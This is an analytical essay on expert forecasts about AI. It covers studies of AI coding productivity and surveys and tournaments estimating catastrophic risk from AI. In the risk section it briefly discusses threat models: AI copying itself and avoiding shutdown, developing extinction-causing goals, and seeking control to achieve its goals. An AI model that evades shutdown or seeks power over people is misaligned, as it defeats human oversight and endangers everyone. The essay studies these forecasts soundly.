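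Holding back tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%. If the developer keeps those two out of the study because doing them by hand would be miserable, the researchers will measure 10%.

Agents also made it unclear how much time to count for a task, because a developer can set one to work and do something else in the meantime. METR concludes that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The machine-learning experts may therefore have been right about what such tools could do for experienced programmers, but expected it too soon.

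People at AI companies report much larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains.

### Ninety per cent of the code

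Dario Amodei made a bolder forecast about programming on 10 March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't specify whose code, so it is fairest to grade the forecast separately for leading AI companies and for programming in general.

| Date | Leading AI companies | Programming in general |
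|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | About 50% of merged code at Anthropic; 50% of new code at Google | 22% of merged code |
| Spring 2026 | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic; 75% of new code at Google | 27% of merged code |
| September 2026 | No newer figure | AI agents started over 40% of proposed changes on GitHub |

Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared program. The first figure for Anthropic is an outside estimate from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that drew partly on conversations with Anthropic staff. Anthropic published the second figure. Google's figures come from its chief executive, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

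The general figures are less reliable. The first two come from *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026), which reports what developers at over 500 organisations believed about their own code. The figure for GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, comes from *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

Even at Anthropic, the forecast of 90% within six months was wrong. In autumn 2025 Amodei called it "absolutely true" within the company, but when the interviewer pressed him, he said it held "on many teams, you know not uniformly". By May 2026 it had nearly come true there. Anthropic's figure was over 80%, which the company thinks is too low because its method misses some of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as human-written. For Anthropic, Amodei's forecast was perhaps eight months too early,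 and company leaders have often made errors about this small in forecasting what AI can do.

In programming generally, AI wrote far less than 90% of code in September 2025, and this was still true a year later. Nobody knows the exact share, because each source counts something different. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, found that 5.3% of the changes to widely used open-source software in July 2026 credited AI. That figure is a minimum, because many developers don't mention using it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI's style and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* dates that estimate to around the end of 2024. Anthropic says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage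 of the company's code at that time. Anthropic's engineers are very unlikely to have used AI less than the average American programmer, so the two figures must come from very different methods.

The gap between Anthropic and everyone else is still too wide for measurement alone to explain. Anthropic's staff get some models early, but its customers could buy very capable ones throughout this period. Reock suggests that most teams hadn't yet changed how they work to take advantage of the newest models. A forecaster would have had to judge how quickly thousands of companies would make that change, and knowing how Claude was trained doesn't help with that.

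In the same answer as the 90% figure, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such work remained, but thought AI would eventually take over that work too.

He also didn't foresee from the general trend which job would change first. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

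### More code than finished software

Even if AI writes 90% of the code, programmers won't necessarily produce ten times as much software, as one company's experience shows. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the program.

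*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company reached its target of doubling output in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Redwood Research had guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers there less than twice as productive.

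Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the doubling, because pull requests also became larger, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment while software did more of the checking. He and colleagues can't give the exact effect of AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

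The gains were largest in newer projects and minimal in old ones, which is consistent with the result of METR's first trial on large, mature projects. They didn't clearly increase after any of the three major model releases during the study, although the records don't include which model each developer used.

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. They measured the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that suggest code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

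| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

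Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by saying that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't replace human effort at all. Suppose that code X and human effort H are equally important at one stage of the work, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, the output of that stage is

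Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Each additional stage that needs people reduces the gain further, so a huge increase in lines of code can lead to only a small increase in releases.

Two other sources identify code review as the obstacle. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Knowing Claude well might help an engineer guess how much code it will write next year, but how much of that code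 reaches users also depends on how quickly people can review it.

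## Estimates of catastrophic risk

Some AI researchers think there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone, and others think the idea is absurd. Nobody can score these estimates yet, and humanity surviving the century would be only weak evidence about whose were better. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the second 99.62%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1 in favour of the second.

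Those two figures are the median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. We can't learn which group was right by waiting, so we have to look at why they disagree, and whether knowledge of how AI models work is part of the reason.

### What each group forecast

The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and those for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

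| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Anything causes a catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Anything causes extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The experts in the last two rows include specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and climate. They were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters, so the disagreement extends beyond AI.

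In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question covers more than extinction and has no deadline, so the 5% isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%.

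The researchers' answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. This is one of several ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for the narrower question, twice the median for the broader one. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

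The public's estimates are even less stable. When the tournament's organisers changed how they asked about existential risk, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from a survey of over 4,000 researchers that they are mostly not concerned about it. This can be consistent with the 5% median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number and still worry more about something else.

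### A smaller disaster and a faster future

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public made in May and June 2026. One question was how likely it is that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

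On this question the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, so they can't simply be complacent about AI. They expect it to cause serious accidents, but in 2022 they doubted that it would kill a tenth of humanity. It may be possible to check this forecast fairly soon, because both groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035.

The panel also forecast the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

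| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at about 6% by 2100. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast the expert expects progress to be, which makes the track record of forecasts about speed relevant. But even an expert certain of rapid progress would typically put the risk at only 10%.

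*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects much higher estimates from several insiders. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". All four work on making AI safe, and newspapers tend to quote people with alarming numbers, so the estimates of these very well-informed people may not be typical.

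### Wanting to slow down

Surveys of attitudes to AI can be mistaken for forecasts of disaster. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared over 5,000 US adults with about 1,000 experts, whom Pew found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

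Experts seem to have become more cautious since then, though the questions differ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one. Of the American public, 64% think AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

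You can't work out someone's estimate of the risk from such an answer. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance may want to slow down because so much is at stake, while another who gives it 20% may oppose slowing down because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead. The public is uneasy about AI, yet it gave a serious AI accident a much lower probability than the experts did.

### Eight weeks of argument

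*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their estimates differ more than those of typical experts and typical superforecasters.

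They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI took power but left most people alive wouldn't count.

The participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

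| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even these small changes may have had little to do with the debate, since many participants gave other reasons for them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

The two groups agreed on some important points. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would be better than people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this agreement as one of the study's most surprising findings.

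The institute traced the remaining gap to four disagreements:

- How long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every last person would be difficult even for a very advanced AI.
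- How well society will respond to the danger.

A specialist in neural networks might have useful things to say about the first two. The third depends more on biology, weapons and how scattered the world's population is, and the fourth on politics. The groups already agreed on whether AI will become better than people at most mental work, which is the question closest to a machine-learning researcher's expertise.

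The participants didn't find a short-term question whose answer would resolve their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap in their estimates, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. A hypothetical example shows why a sceptic would expect her estimate to change so little. Suppose she gives the discovery a 5% chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 1% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, which she considers 95% likely, her estimate should fall to about 0.07%.

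### Do the worried know something?

Severin Field's 2025 survey suggests that concerned experts may be more familiar than sceptics with the arguments about AI risk, rather than more knowledgeable about how models work. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published research or worked in machine learning. Among the 111 who replied, those least familiar with the arguments were also the least worried.

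The arguments may be good, so people who learn them become worried, or worried people may go looking for the arguments. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. One person in ten replied, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to take part.

The institute's debate is a better test because it presented the arguments to people who had not been convinced by them. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics could explain the case for concern, but their forecast had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. So ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason their estimate was low. AI researchers who have never heard the arguments might react differently, since they could more easily judge whether each step fits how models are trained.

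### Do the worried choose to study AI risk?

People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, just as people who expect rapid progress are more likely to build AI. A survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk suggests how strong this effect can be. Before the event, the audience answered a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers. Their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median fell in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, but also to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

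Self-selection can explain why Pew's experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, while specialists in AI risk are more worried than almost anyone. Pew's experts had mostly chosen to work on AI, and the specialists had chosen to work on its dangers. Knowledge of how models work can't easily explain both patterns, because the two groups share much of that knowledge.

A high median estimate among specialists in AI risk is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because many of them would not have become specialists if they had thought the risk was low. They may still be right, since someone convinced by excellent evidence that AI was dangerous would probably also want to work on the problem.

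### Which history to use

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the next century is like those, the chance of extinction is roughly 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. If AI becomes much more intelligent than people, this history looks more relevant than humanity's long survival, but people, unlike those mammals, can foresee danger and pass laws to reduce it.

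The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50%, the chance of extinction is about 3%. But the concerned group's summary of its position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a probability of 50%, the chance of extinction is about 97%. The same arithmetic gives a low or high estimate depending on which outcome is assumed to require many conditions.

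Assuming that technology would change slowly worked badly for the superforecasters on AI tests but rather better on carbon capture and hydrogen. If that assumption were distorting their view of AI risk, one might expect participants with higher risk estimates to have made better short-term forecasts. They should have made worse ones if worried people generally exaggerate.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 38 settled tournament questions to test whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament results therefore don't support the claim that the best forecasters are relaxed about AI, or that they are worried.

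The test was weak, though. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and most participants were about equally accurate, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Skill at predicting the next three years may also have little to do with skill at predicting the next 75. More of the questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

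### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Experts who understand how neural networks work can still disagree widely about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research that made today's networks possible. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Bengio told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

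Hinton does draw on how neural networks work when he argues that digital minds may come to surpass ours. A thousand copies of one network can each read different text and then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns what all of them have read. People can share knowledge only by talking and writing, which is far slower. He also argues that gaining more control would help a system achieve almost any goal, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

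LeCun also knows that networks can share weights, but he thinks the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and isn't part of intelligence, so engineers don't have to build it into machines. He expects them to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks language models are a dead end, which makes the danger look remote to him. Bengio is less confident that safety will keep up, because companies are racing to build systems that act on their own. He has proposed building AI that explains the world without pursuing goals.

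Their differences closely match those in the institute's debate. They disagree about when AI will surpass people, what goals it will have and whether society will deal with the problem in time. LeCun's low opinion of language models is a technical judgement, and his past predictions about them give some reason to doubt it. But Hinton was badly wrong in the opposite direction about radiologists, so their past forecasts don't clearly favour either man.

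Hinton and Bengio became much more worried around 2023. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Like the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, both seem to have changed their minds because of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. They have since become more insistent. Both signed a warning from AI pioneers that the world isn't ready for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

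### An ability that arrived early

Estimates of risk often depend on when AI will be able to do something dangerous, and experts can get this wrong even in their own subject. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The median specialist gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

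The institute then asked how this would change if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about solving problems in laboratory experiments. The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5% a year. Over ten years, that would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 3% to 14%.

Most of the specialists expected models to reach this level only after 2030, but tests in spring 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 already had. On the full test o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. By the specialists' reasoning, this made the risk about five times their estimate for the present.

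That reasoning may be too pessimistic, because a model that answers written questions well won't necessarily help a beginner to grow a virus. But the specialists were clearly wrong about the date. They already knew a great deal about viruses, and learning more wouldn't have shown them how good o3 was. Someone had to give o3 the test to find that out, which didn't require knowing how it worked.
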